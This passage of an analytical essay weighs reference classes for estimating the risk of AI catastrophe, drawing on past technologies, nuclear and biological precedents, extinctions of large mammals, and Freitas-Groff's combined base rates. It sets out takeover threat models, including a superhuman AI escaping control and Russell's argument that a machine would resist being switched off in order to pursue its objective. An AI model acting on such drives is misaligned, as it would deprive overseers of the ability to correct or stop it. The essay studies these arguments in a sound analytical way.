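| Employment and wages were rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI (May) | Yes |
| Claude wrote 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software (May) | No |
| Google's AI agents built an operating system for $916.92 (May) | No |
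| Anthropic's models made two years of progress in one (November) | No |

The first two rows are Thompson's evidence, as Kapoor and Narayanan report it. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the study of earlier technologies, calling generative AI adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". It argues that most people adopt a tool only after others have shown them that it is useful. It offers no statistics, but it suggests why a technology can improve much faster than most people's use of it.

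The operating system shows how far costs have fallen. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note, the agents used 2.6 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, at about 35 cents per million. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a software company can run a team of agents for less than the price of a laptop. People still had to do some work, since the instructions ran to many thousands of lines. Even with cheap agents, retraining staff still costs money and changing the law still takes effort.

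The last row comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), METR spent three months embedded inside Anthropic. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and that AI help with writing code accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' progress without that help, instead of two.

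Narayanan warns against reading too much into AI use inside laboratories. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he says, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. People still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify in advance, so delegating tasks is not the same as making progress. Anthropic's own chart shows 0 percent at the highest level of automation.

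METR's estimate is a partial answer to this, since it measures improvement in models and not just more delegation. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to how useful AI is in practice, but they accept them as a measure of progress in methods, and methods are what a self-improving system would need to improve. Work can also speed up greatly despite a human bottleneck. If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process runs ten times faster.

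The figures that fit the class cover the whole economy, while the exceptions come from AI companies and software. The mechanism predicts roughly this pattern, because programmers can test AI's work quickly and AI companies need few outsiders to cooperate. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but a doubling of the pace at one company does not establish that. Still, slow change in offices and hospitals is poor evidence about a danger that pessimists expect to start in an AI lab.

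### Nuclear and biological technologies

Nuclear and biological technologies are also past technologies, and their record is less comforting. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later, in August 1945. The bomb did not require factories to reorganise or the public to change its habits. David measured the forty years electricity took to deliver its main benefits, but a technology can do great harm long before it has spread.

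An optimist can correctly object that bombs are not general-purpose technologies, but the definition includes only technologies that spread widely, so it excludes those that were dangerous without spreading. AI may belong in both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, as people in most fields do.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the right nuclear comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country that runs the reactor. Fear of such accidents turned the public against nuclear power in many countries. This is a sensible reason for separating the two, because it identifies what caused the race. But the paper leaves out military AI, saying it needs deeper study. Its reassurance therefore covers only civilian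 AI, while its critics at the AI Futures Project name the military as one of the three users that matter most.

There is still no agreed base rate for nuclear war, even after eighty years of nuclear weapons. Counting one nuclear conflict in eighty years gives a risk of 1.25 percent a year, or about 27 percent over 25 years. Someone who leaves out 1945, because only one country had the bomb then, starts from an observed rate of zero. The AI Futures Project reports that the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten.

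Biological technology shows that societies do not always learn from accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty banning biological weapons. Its officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992, so outsiders could not correct the fault.

Including these cases makes controls look more necessary, though it doesn't show that controls on AI would work. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military force. It worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. A biological attack also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials. AI has no equivalent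 of uranium, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions could gain a few months at most, and that governments should spend more on defences.

They also cite controls that went too far. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Attackers and defenders could also both use automated tools for finding software flaws. Defenders eventually gained more from these tools, but only after a period when a fifteen-year-old could bring down major websites.

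If AI has no equivalent of uranium, it lacks one of the things that kept the nuclear record from being worse. An optimist who excludes nuclear weapons from the reference class because AI is harder to control therefore removes a bad precedent for a reason that makes AI look more dangerous. The encryption case is more encouraging, but it applies only where defenders can repair the damage and try again.

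## Species displaced by smarter rivals

Pessimists favour a reference class of living creatures instead of inventions. Humans became more intelligent than other animals and now decide what happens to most of the large ones. Pessimists infer that people would similarly lose control of their own future if they built machines more intelligent than themselves. Some forecasters who worry about AI start from this history. Yudkowsky's class of changes in how well-designed things come about is related, but it provides less evidence about what happens to the creatures that were there first.

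### The gorilla problem

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* breaks the reasoning into three steps, roughly as follows:

1. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because they have greater cognitive abilities.
2. So if something with greater cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
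3. Advanced AI will be such a thing.

The first step explains the success of one species, and the second turns that explanation into a general rule. The rule also covers surviving species such as gorillas, which have no say in whether their forests remain standing.

Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Russell says that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

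People expressed this idea before it had a name. The *Economist* ended its review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by saying that the arrival of "a second intelligent species" deserved hard thinking. In 2015 Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never switched humanity off, and answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that two species will conflict if both want to be the dominant one.

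Some later versions of the argument are more guarded. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" if AI systems do not want to obey us, which allows for the possibility that they will. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but often uses it when he has time for only two sentences about AI risk.

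Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more confident in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first chapter, supplemented online by *Resources for Chapter 1*, calls intelligence "Humanity's Special Power". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. On the book's website, they say in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process. They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

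### What happened to the large mammals

Most of the large mammals on three continents died out between about 52,000 and 9,000 years ago. Our World in Data reports the losses by genus, a group of closely related species. The last column of the table covers mammals of every size over the past 129,000 years, using counts from *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024).

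| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Mammal species of all sizes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 21 percent | 29 of 1,153 (3 percent) |
| Eurasia | 35 percent | 53 of 1,485 (4 percent) |
| North America | 72 percent | 60 of 855 (7 percent) |
| South America | 83 percent | 65 of 1,268 (5 percent) |
| Australia | 88 percent | 63 of 532 (12 percent) |

The largest animals suffered most. Svenning and colleagues list 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, and 46 of them are extinct, including the mammoths and the giant ground sloths. Africa lost the smallest share, perhaps because its animals had lived alongside humans and their extinct relatives for a very long time. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no experience of humans when people first arrived.

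Our World in Data estimates that only about 5 million people were alive in 8,000 BC, when the extinctions were almost over. If hunter-gatherers caused them, a small population of one species can displace others long before it has cities or industry.

Most of the animals that survived became rarer. Researchers have used the genomes of 139 surviving species of large mammals to estimate their past populations. Svenning and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of these species declined sharply in prehistoric times and that none increased significantly. About 47 percent of mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are now vulnerable or endangered.

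A few displaced species have recovered. Since the early 1960s, Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800 percent and its bison by more than 16,000 percent, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance among people. An optimist can take this as evidence that a dominant species may come to care about the others, while a pessimist can answer that the wolves could not recover until people changed their minds.

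Domesticated animals are harder to classify. The aurochs, a wild ox, died out, but measured by living descendants it did very well, because cattle are among the most numerous large animals on Earth. But people decide when cattle breed and die, and few would consider a similar future for humanity a success.

### People or climate

These extinctions belong in the reference class only if people caused them, and researchers still disagree about that. The main alternative explanation is the severe climate change of the last ice age.

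Svenning and colleagues argue that climate had little to do with the extinctions. Earlier ice ages were as severe or worse, but they did not kill large animals selectively. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both. Losses were also heavy in places where the climate changed relatively little, such as California and southern Australia. And the extinctions came at different times: mainly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, from 20,000 to 15,000 years ago onward in the Americas, and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand.

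Other researchers are divided over what caused the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 23 percent named humans as the main cause, 23 percent named climate and 20 percent blamed both. Most of the rest named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured humans over climate by 36 percent to 17 percent, while papers in Quaternary science, which studies the ice ages, favoured climate over humans by 31 percent to 15 percent. Svenning and colleagues work at a centre for ecology, and their emphasis on humans matches the more common view in that field.

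The disagreement among papers means that the continental figures should not be treated as a record of what humans did, although counting papers cannot show who is right. Some Australian species may have survived for tens of thousands of years after people arrived. The evidence from islands is much less controversial, and almost all the island studies in the review attributed extinctions at least partly to people. So the arrival of humans can certainly wipe out large animals, and the argument over climate is mostly about how often it did.

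How people drove other species extinct also affects how well the comparison fits AI. Overhunting is a poor model, because an AI would have no reason to hunt people for food. But researchers increasingly also point to indirect pressures such as fire and habitat destruction. These are closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, since they think humanity would die as a side effect of an AI's use of resources.

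### One case or thousands

Suppose that people did cause all of these extinctions. The base rate still depends on what counts as a case:

| What counts as a case | Displaced | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival of a far more intelligent species | 1 of 1 | 100 percent |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | 46 of 57 | 81 percent |
| Mainland mammals of 45 kilograms or more | 151 of 292 | 52 percent |
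| Mainland mammals of any size | 221 of 4,867 | 5 percent |

(The last three rows come from Svenning and colleagues' counts and include only extinctions. The last two leave out marine mammals and species that lived only on islands.)

A pessimist could justify the second row by saying that people, like mammoths, breed slowly and need a lot of space. An optimist could justify the last by saying that most mammals have survived us without difficulty, and could lower the figure further by adding insects and plants, few of which died out. Taken literally, the comparison would put people among the species weighing between 45 and 100 kilograms, 32 percent of which died out. Body weight best separates the species that died out from those that survived, but nobody argues from it because it has no obvious bearing on what an AI would do to us. The record does not show that the less intelligent species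 fared worse, since elephants suffered far more than mice.

Counting by genus gives yet another figure, because a genus is lost only when its last species dies out. If one species survives, the genus doesn't count as a loss, even if all the others are extinct. The figure also depends on the region. Horses died out in North America but survived in Eurasia, so they count as a loss in North America but not worldwide.

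The fates of thousands of species provide less evidence than that many independent cases would, because the same newcomer affected all of them. Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of cases *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the outcomes. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the 292 larger mammals count as about two independent cases. Treating each continent or island as a separate arrival would give perhaps a dozen cases, but the newcomers were humans every time, so we would learn more about humans but not about how other intelligent newcomers would behave.

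With humans as the only case, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Under the Beta(*a*, *b*) prior used for technology panics, one catastrophe in one case gives an estimate of (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). A uniform prior gives 67 percent. Someone who starts at 1 percent, as confident as if they had already seen a hundred cases, moves only to 2 percent.

The outcome also needs a definition. Gorillas are a reassuring case if the outcome is extinction, but a frightening one if it is losing control over one's own future, which has happened to nearly every large animal. An existential catastrophe includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, so a future in which people survived as gorillas do would probably qualify, and the extinction figures would then understate the danger.

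Svenning and colleagues also leave other human species out of their counts. Neanderthals may be the closest comparison, because they made tools and were much nearer to us in intelligence than mammoths were. They too disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. A pessimist would want to include these species, but they would add only a few cases, all with modern humans as the newcomer.

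European settlers took control of the Americas and Australia from the people who lived there, although the settlers were not a more intelligent species. They had better weapons and larger states, and they brought diseases to which the locals had no resistance. If displaced human societies belong in the reference class, a group can lose control of its future to a rival that is no more intelligent, which should worry people about AI. But these cases also undermine the first step of the argument, because they suggest that power comes largely from technology and organisation. Unlike extinct species, many conquered peoples also survived and later regained their independence.

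### Designed by the species it might displace

The ancestors of gorillas had no influence over how humans turned out, while AI companies choose what to build and train it to behave as they want. A Taipei Times (2024) commentary on the gorilla problem notes this difference, pointing out that people would be creating their rivals on purpose. An optimist can argue that AI falls outside this reference class, because none of the displaced species trained its rivals.

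Pessimists reply that training may not produce what the trainers want. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all once it becomes more capable. The book supports this with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving children, but their descendants invented contraception.

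That comparison reverses the roles in the gorilla problem, where people are in the gorillas' position. Here people represent the AI, and evolution represents the AI company. Both comparisons rely on a single species, humans, so the second adds little independent support to the first. Unlike evolution, developers also have intentions and can inspect their systems and retrain them, though whether they can do so well enough is disputed.

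In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book that includes the gorilla problem, Russell makes a more direct argument that does not depend on what happened to any animal. He argues that AI developers usually give a machine a fixed objective but cannot specify everything they care about, so a machine that pursues the objective very capably will cause harm that its makers did not intend or foresee.

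The nearest biological parallel to training is domestication. Over many generations, breeders turned wolves into dogs and aurochs into cattle, and both are mostly docile. This is encouraging evidence that one creature can shape another. But the breeders were more intelligent than the animals they shaped, while people training a superhuman AI would be less intelligent than the AI.

The pessimists' replies show that designing an AI doesn't guarantee control over it, but they don't justify giving AI the same base rate as displaced species. The chance that people lose control then depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Lawfare lists this among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. The others are whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The history of displaced species bears mainly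 on whether an AI could overthrow humanity.

### No history of rivalry

Unlike humans, AI did not evolve by competing for food, territory and mates. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker says that people who fear a takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun similarly sees no reason for an AI to have a self-preservation instinct unless somebody builds one in.

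Russell answers that such drives would appear anyway, as steps towards whatever objective the machine has. A machine will fail at its task if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't mind being off. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. Russell concludes that "just switch it off" is no better a plan than trying to beat a champion Go program by putting stones on the right squares.

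People did not see most of the species they displaced as rivals. Farmers who clear a forest usually want the land and may never think about what lives there. This is some evidence that the absence of rivalry offers little protection if both sides need the same resources. It would help more if the AI had modest goals or had reasons to value people, but the fate of species like the mammoth is not evidence of whether it will.

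Conflict also doesn't have to end with one side wiping out the other. In the comments on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about the comparison, one reader brings up the Hawk-Dove game. John Maynard Smith and George Price devised it in 1973 to explain why animals such as stags often yield to a rival without a fight. Hawks fight for a resource and Doves give way. If a player gains *V* from the resource and loses a larger amount *C* when beaten in a fight, the population settles where a share *V*/*C* are Hawks. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, one in five are Hawks. The reader adds that a less intelligent player can win some contests of this sort by committing in advance to never backing down.

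The game explains restraint between opponents who can hurt each other about equally. Neither side gains much from fighting because defeat would be so damaging. Mammoths could not hurt hunters enough to make people stop hunting them, and if a superhuman AI could defeat humanity with little loss to itself, it would have no reason for restraint under this model. The model is therefore most reassuring about the early stages, when an AI is only slightly more capable than people and they can still do it serious damage.

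### A class chosen for its outcome

Humans come to mind because they dominate other species so completely. The forum post compares other animals that live side by side, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are probably more intelligent, but they do not rule over leopards, which sometimes kill them. AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants, which have not dominated moths in any obvious sense. If the reference class included every pair of species that differ in intelligence, the more intelligent one would seldom be in control.

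Pessimists can reply that these gaps in intelligence are too small to matter and that humans crossed a threshold. The post accepts that something like this must have happened but finds no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that a similar divide separates us from future AI. Restricting the class to creatures that crossed the threshold leaves only humans, and we infer that they crossed it from the fact that they won.

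Several commenters think the threshold was culture. People learn from each other reliably enough for knowledge to build up over generations, while most of what a chimpanzee works out is lost when it dies. One recommends *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that chimpanzees match or beat people at some mental tasks and that a person without inherited knowledge would struggle to survive in the wild. AI Impacts lists a similar objection to the first step.

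If culture is what matters, optimists and pessimists can both use it. Humans already accumulate knowledge, so AI might do the same thing faster, with no new difference in kind. But a large difference in speed might be enough by itself. One commenter notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas an AI could copy itself, with everything it has learned, in seconds or minutes. Another imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on, and expects to be overwhelmed by events within a few such days. These arguments are about how AI works and don't depend on the comparison with gorillas.

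Another comment quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. His dates are hard to reconcile with the extinctions if people caused them, because Australia's large animals had died out by about 40,000 years ago. Chapman may still be right that culture mattered more than individual brainpower, since those hunters already had tools and shared knowledge.

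Russell rejects a different objection, that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and this has not helped them. This answers anyone who thinks a machine must beat us at everything before it becomes dangerous. But it does not identify which abilities lead to control. Being superhuman at one thing is not enough, since a pocket calculator already is.

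Russell also lists, among arguments that hardly merit refutation, the claim that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. He is right that the past is no guarantee, but the gorilla problem would be equally weak if it were only an induction from one species. It is useful as a counterexample to the claim that a less intelligent species can always keep control, since one case is enough to refute that. It doesn't show how often control fails. Someone who wants a frequency could also consult other reference classes, as the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff does with corporations and present-day AI.

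### Is 5 percent the overconfident figure?

Some pessimists do use the class to get a probability. In 2025 the AI researcher Leo Gao complained on LessWrong about an argument that had just reappeared in a tweet. Pessimists who make it point out that people call a 95 percent chance of doom overconfident but don't object to 5 percent, which means being 95 percent sure of survival. They then say that 95 percent is a bold claim only in the listener's reference class, and that 5 percent is bolder if the class is all the occasions when something more intelligent emerged.

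The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the prior. The table shows how much more likely the evidence must be under one outcome than the other to move someone from each prior to each figure.

| Prior chance of doom | Evidence needed to reach 5 percent | Evidence needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 to 1 for doom | 1,881 to 1 for doom |
| 50 percent | 19 to 1 against doom | 19 to 1 for doom |
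| 80 percent | 76 to 1 against doom | 4.75 to 1 for doom |

Someone who starts with a prior of 80 percent, about the share of the largest plant-eaters that died out, does need far stronger evidence to arrive at 5 percent than to arrive at a high estimate. The reverse is true for someone who starts with a prior of 1 percent, so the argument can only persuade people who have already accepted the pessimist's reference class.

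Gao argued that switching reference classes does not work because most people have heard about the end of the world mainly from cranks and scammers. They put the pessimist in that class, and a clever switch makes them more suspicious. Gao advised pessimists to stop doing this and first give people reasons to trust them. Gao based the claim on personal observation, including having once argued this way, and not on a study. Gao also called the post more of a "shower thought" than a worked-out position.

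A critic agreed that the argument would not persuade someone who suspects a scam, but objected to Gao's defense of that person's reasoning as correct in general. Gao had said that people should demand more evidence for bigger claims and use reference classes that have led to good decisions in real life. The critic thought the first rule made sense only where people might have shaped a claim to spread well, whether or not it was true. Otherwise, in the critic's view, a claim is not less likely to be true just because it predicts something terrible.

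Gao replied that evaluating evidence takes time, so people need shortcuts to decide which claims to examine. A third commenter partly agreed with Gao, saying that small events are more common than large ones and that people usually have better evidence for their small claims. The critic answered that big claims are also more worth checking. Gao and the critic still disagreed about the rules of reasoning when the discussion ended, though the critic accepted that Gao had not been dishonest.

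Gao's argument works better as advice about what to pay attention to than about what to believe. Someone who gets a hundred warnings of doom can reasonably ignore most of them, but doing so doesn't show that they are false.

The critic also suggested replacing the phrase "reference class" with the specific rule of thumb, which here would be that more intelligent things take control from less intelligent ones. A listener can then ask whether that rule holds for chimpanzees and leopards.

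## Whether several reference classes can be combined into one estimate

Forecasters who can't decide between reference classes can use every plausible one and give more weight to those they trust more. Some people on LessWrong recommend saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are always others.

### The weighted average

The simplest way to combine classes is a weighted average. If class *i* has the base rate *r*ᵢ and the forecaster gives it the weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined estimate is:

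*p* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the right reference class for a new case has a base rate of 1 percent, and a 30 percent chance that it has a base rate of 20 percent. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7 percent.

Combining reference classes means judging how much weight to give each one instead of judging which one to use. Using a single class amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Election forecasters can set their weights by checking how well polls and economic data predicted earlier results. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, so the weights have to come from opinions about which past cases AI resembles.

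The formula also assumes that exactly one class is the right guide. AI may belong to several at once, like Alfred at the rodeo, and the features that put it in each class may add to each other's effects. Smokers who have worked with asbestos, for example, get lung cancer at a higher rate than either smokers or asbestos workers as a whole. A weighted average of those two rates can't be that high, because an average never exceeds the highest figure in it.

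### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied this approach to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at thinking in general. He believed that nobody had tried it before. He collected dozens of estimates in six classes, five of which provide a rate for human extinction. These are his figures for a period of fifty years:

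| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest and highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 6.69 percent | 0.524 percent | 0 to 67 percent |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94 percent | 2.78 percent | 0.61 to 6.33 percent |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.29 percent | 0.0645 percent | almost 0 to 58.5 percent |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.0718 percent | 0.139 percent | 0 to 0.52 percent |
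| Known threats of human extinction | 0.00539 percent | 0.000365 percent | 0 to 0.056 percent |

(The study prints 0.104 percent as the highest estimate for AI systems, but that is the ten-year figure. Fifty years at the same annual rate gives 0.52 percent.)

The sixth class, governments and companies, only bears on how much power an AI might acquire.

The classes differ greatly in quality. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the zero-catastrophe formula with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and counts between about 7 and 81 inventions, depending on what he treats as separate. The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, whose rates come from physics or statistical models because none has wiped out humanity. The highest figure for product defects is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, which is at best a loose upper limit on how often a product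 is disastrous. To estimate the chance that today's AI systems would kill everyone, he had to extrapolate from a handful of deaths to 8 billion, and none of the statistical distributions he tried passed a test of fit.

For displaced species, he starts with the share of large mammals that died out soon after humans arrived, which he takes as 50 percent of species or 67 percent of genera. He knows of no other intelligent species that caused extinctions on this scale, so he also averages the human figures over humanity's relatives. Averaging over eight species of great ape reduces 50 percent to 6.25 percent, and averaging over 450 species of primate reduces it to 0.11 percent. This counts the arrival of each monkey or lemur species as another case in which an intelligent newcomer did no great harm. Pessimists who think humans crossed a threshold would reject most of those cases, which would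 remove most of the low estimates in the class.

Freitas-Groff also combines estimates from two assumptions about how fast a superhuman AI would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, it would cause hardly any extinctions in its first fifty years, so he sets the human-based figures to zero. If the pace depends on the amount of thinking done, he keeps the figures in full, because he expects AI to match all the computation human brains had done by the time of the extinctions well within those fifty years.

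### Weights and means

Freitas-Groff begins with equal weights within and across the classes. He lowers the weight of estimates that largely repeat each other, and sometimes raises an estimate's weight if the intuitive case for it is strong. He gives the most weight to displaced species, followed by known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes.

An exchange in the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* shows how judgement affects the weights. A reader suggested adding a class of other human species displaced by modern humans. Freitas-Groff thought that perhaps one of about 18 had died out because of us, but found the evidence too unclear to include the class. He instead gave more weight to displaced species in general, because the rates seemed similar. Someone reading only the list of classes would not know that other human species had affected the result.

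He then summarises the estimates with two kinds of average. The arithmetic mean is the weighted average above. For the geometric mean, he converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together with the weights as exponents, and converts the result back:

odds = (odds₁)^*w*₁ × (odds₂)^*w*₂ × … × (oddsₙ)^*w*ₙ

A single estimate of 0 would make the product 0, and an estimate of 1 has infinite odds. He therefore winsorises the estimates, replacing each 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. Many of the estimates for AI systems are 0, so this replacement raises their geometric mean above their arithmetic mean in the table.

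The arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds can differ considerably. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the chance of something at 1 percent and 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2 percent. If the first expert had said one in a million, the arithmetic mean would be 5 percent and the geometric mean would give about 0.03 percent. A very low estimate has little effect on the arithmetic mean but greatly lowers the geometric mean.

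A common rule of thumb is to use the arithmetic mean for estimates that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean for estimates from experts who have each considered all the evidence. Suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50 percent chance of collapsing tonight and another says the chance is practically zero. If one of them has made a mistake and nobody knows which, the chance is close to the arithmetic mean of 25 percent. That makes the house too dangerous to sleep in, although the geometric mean could make it look safe.

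Reference classes are more like the two surveyors than like well-informed experts. The very low rate for asteroids and exploding stars does not reflect any judgement about AI, so it should not cancel out a high rate from another class. This favours the arithmetic mean, but only to the extent that the classes are alternatives.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the classes put the prior probability of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The averages across all the classes range from about 0.03 percent with geometric means to about 4 percent with arithmetic means, so the choice of mean changes the estimate more than a hundredfold.

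(He does not explain how he arrived at 1 in 6. It is close to the 16.8 percent he gets by dividing the 67 percent of lost genera among the four genera of great apes.)

A simpler example shows how much the combined estimate depends on the weights. It uses three of his fifty-year rates: 0.005 percent for known threats, 3.94 percent for threatening inventions and 6.69 percent for displaced species. The last column replaces the 6.69 percent with the geometric mean for species, 0.524 percent.

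| Weight on threats / inventions / species | Estimate | Estimate with the geometric mean for species |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 1.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| One third each | 3.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | 5.7 percent | 0.8 percent |

Moving most of the weight from known threats to species raises the estimate from 1.1 to 5.7 percent, about fivefold. Changing the mean for species then cuts the 5.7 to 0.8, about sevenfold. Two people could agree on every class and every weight and still disagree by that much over what looks like a technical detail. (The body of the study gives 8.24 and 0.907 percent for species instead of 6.69 and 0.524. With those figures, the bottom row becomes 7.0 and 1.1 percent.)

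Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how finely someone divides the classes. Weighting the five extinction classes equally gives an estimate of 2.6 percent. If asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and biological weapons count as four classes instead of one, the estimate falls to about 1.6 percent.

Freitas-Groff also expects the rate for known threats to be too low for AI, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, can pursue a goal. He expects the rate for inventions to be too high, because the formula starts from a 50 percent chance of extinction. Averaging the two might give a sensible answer, but only by luck. Correcting each rate before averaging would be better, but optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how much to correct for an AI's ability to pursue goals.

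His result for power surprised him more than his result for extinction. He estimated that a superhuman AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's resources, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. Some of the higher figures come from governments and companies. Government spending, for example, equals about 44 percent of the US economy. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe should fall between his figures for extinction and for control, since people could survive but permanently lose power.

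The estimate for control is harder to interpret because it mixes shares of land and money with the chance that a major invention transforms the world. In the comments, Freitas-Groff explained that people might still decide what AI does with the resources it controls. For example, a company that runs its warehouses with AI has not necessarily lost control of them.

### Does combining classes end the tennis?

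Freitas-Groff considers the objection that using many reference classes is still reference class tennis, just with more classes. He finds the objection "informative but not all that damning". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, however many classes people propose, and that the spread of rates gives some idea of what range is reasonable. Comparing the classes also makes it clear which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

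The last answer is the most convincing. Freitas-Groff finds an extinction rate well above 20 percent in only one class, large mammals after humans arrived. Someone who puts the risk at 60 percent must therefore either rely heavily on that comparison or have other evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff thinks humans may be a special case because other species have caused so few extinctions. But he also admits that humans are the most intelligent species in the class, so they may be the most relevant case.

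The second answer is weaker, because the spread depends on who made the list. If optimists had added comic books and cameras, the rates would have clustered near zero. Freitas-Groff says that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large" and that existential risk in the single digits or low double digits is consistent with his classes. He also doesn't treat his prior as a final answer, and his own estimates ended up higher than the priors in the study.

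### The case against using such numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in July 2024, rejects the whole approach as a basis for government decisions. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Counting past cases.** They think no reference class is close enough to AI to justify a number.
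- **Deducing it from a theory.** Researchers have estimated how much computation AGI might need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions tenuous, and point out that the answer would still not tell us whether people could control the result.
- **Trusting a forecaster's judgement.** A good record elsewhere may not carry over. If someone who is excellent at calling elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it.

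If they are right about the first, combining classes does not help, because averaging can cancel out random errors but not a fault that all the classes share.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is very hard to tell from a forecasting record whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

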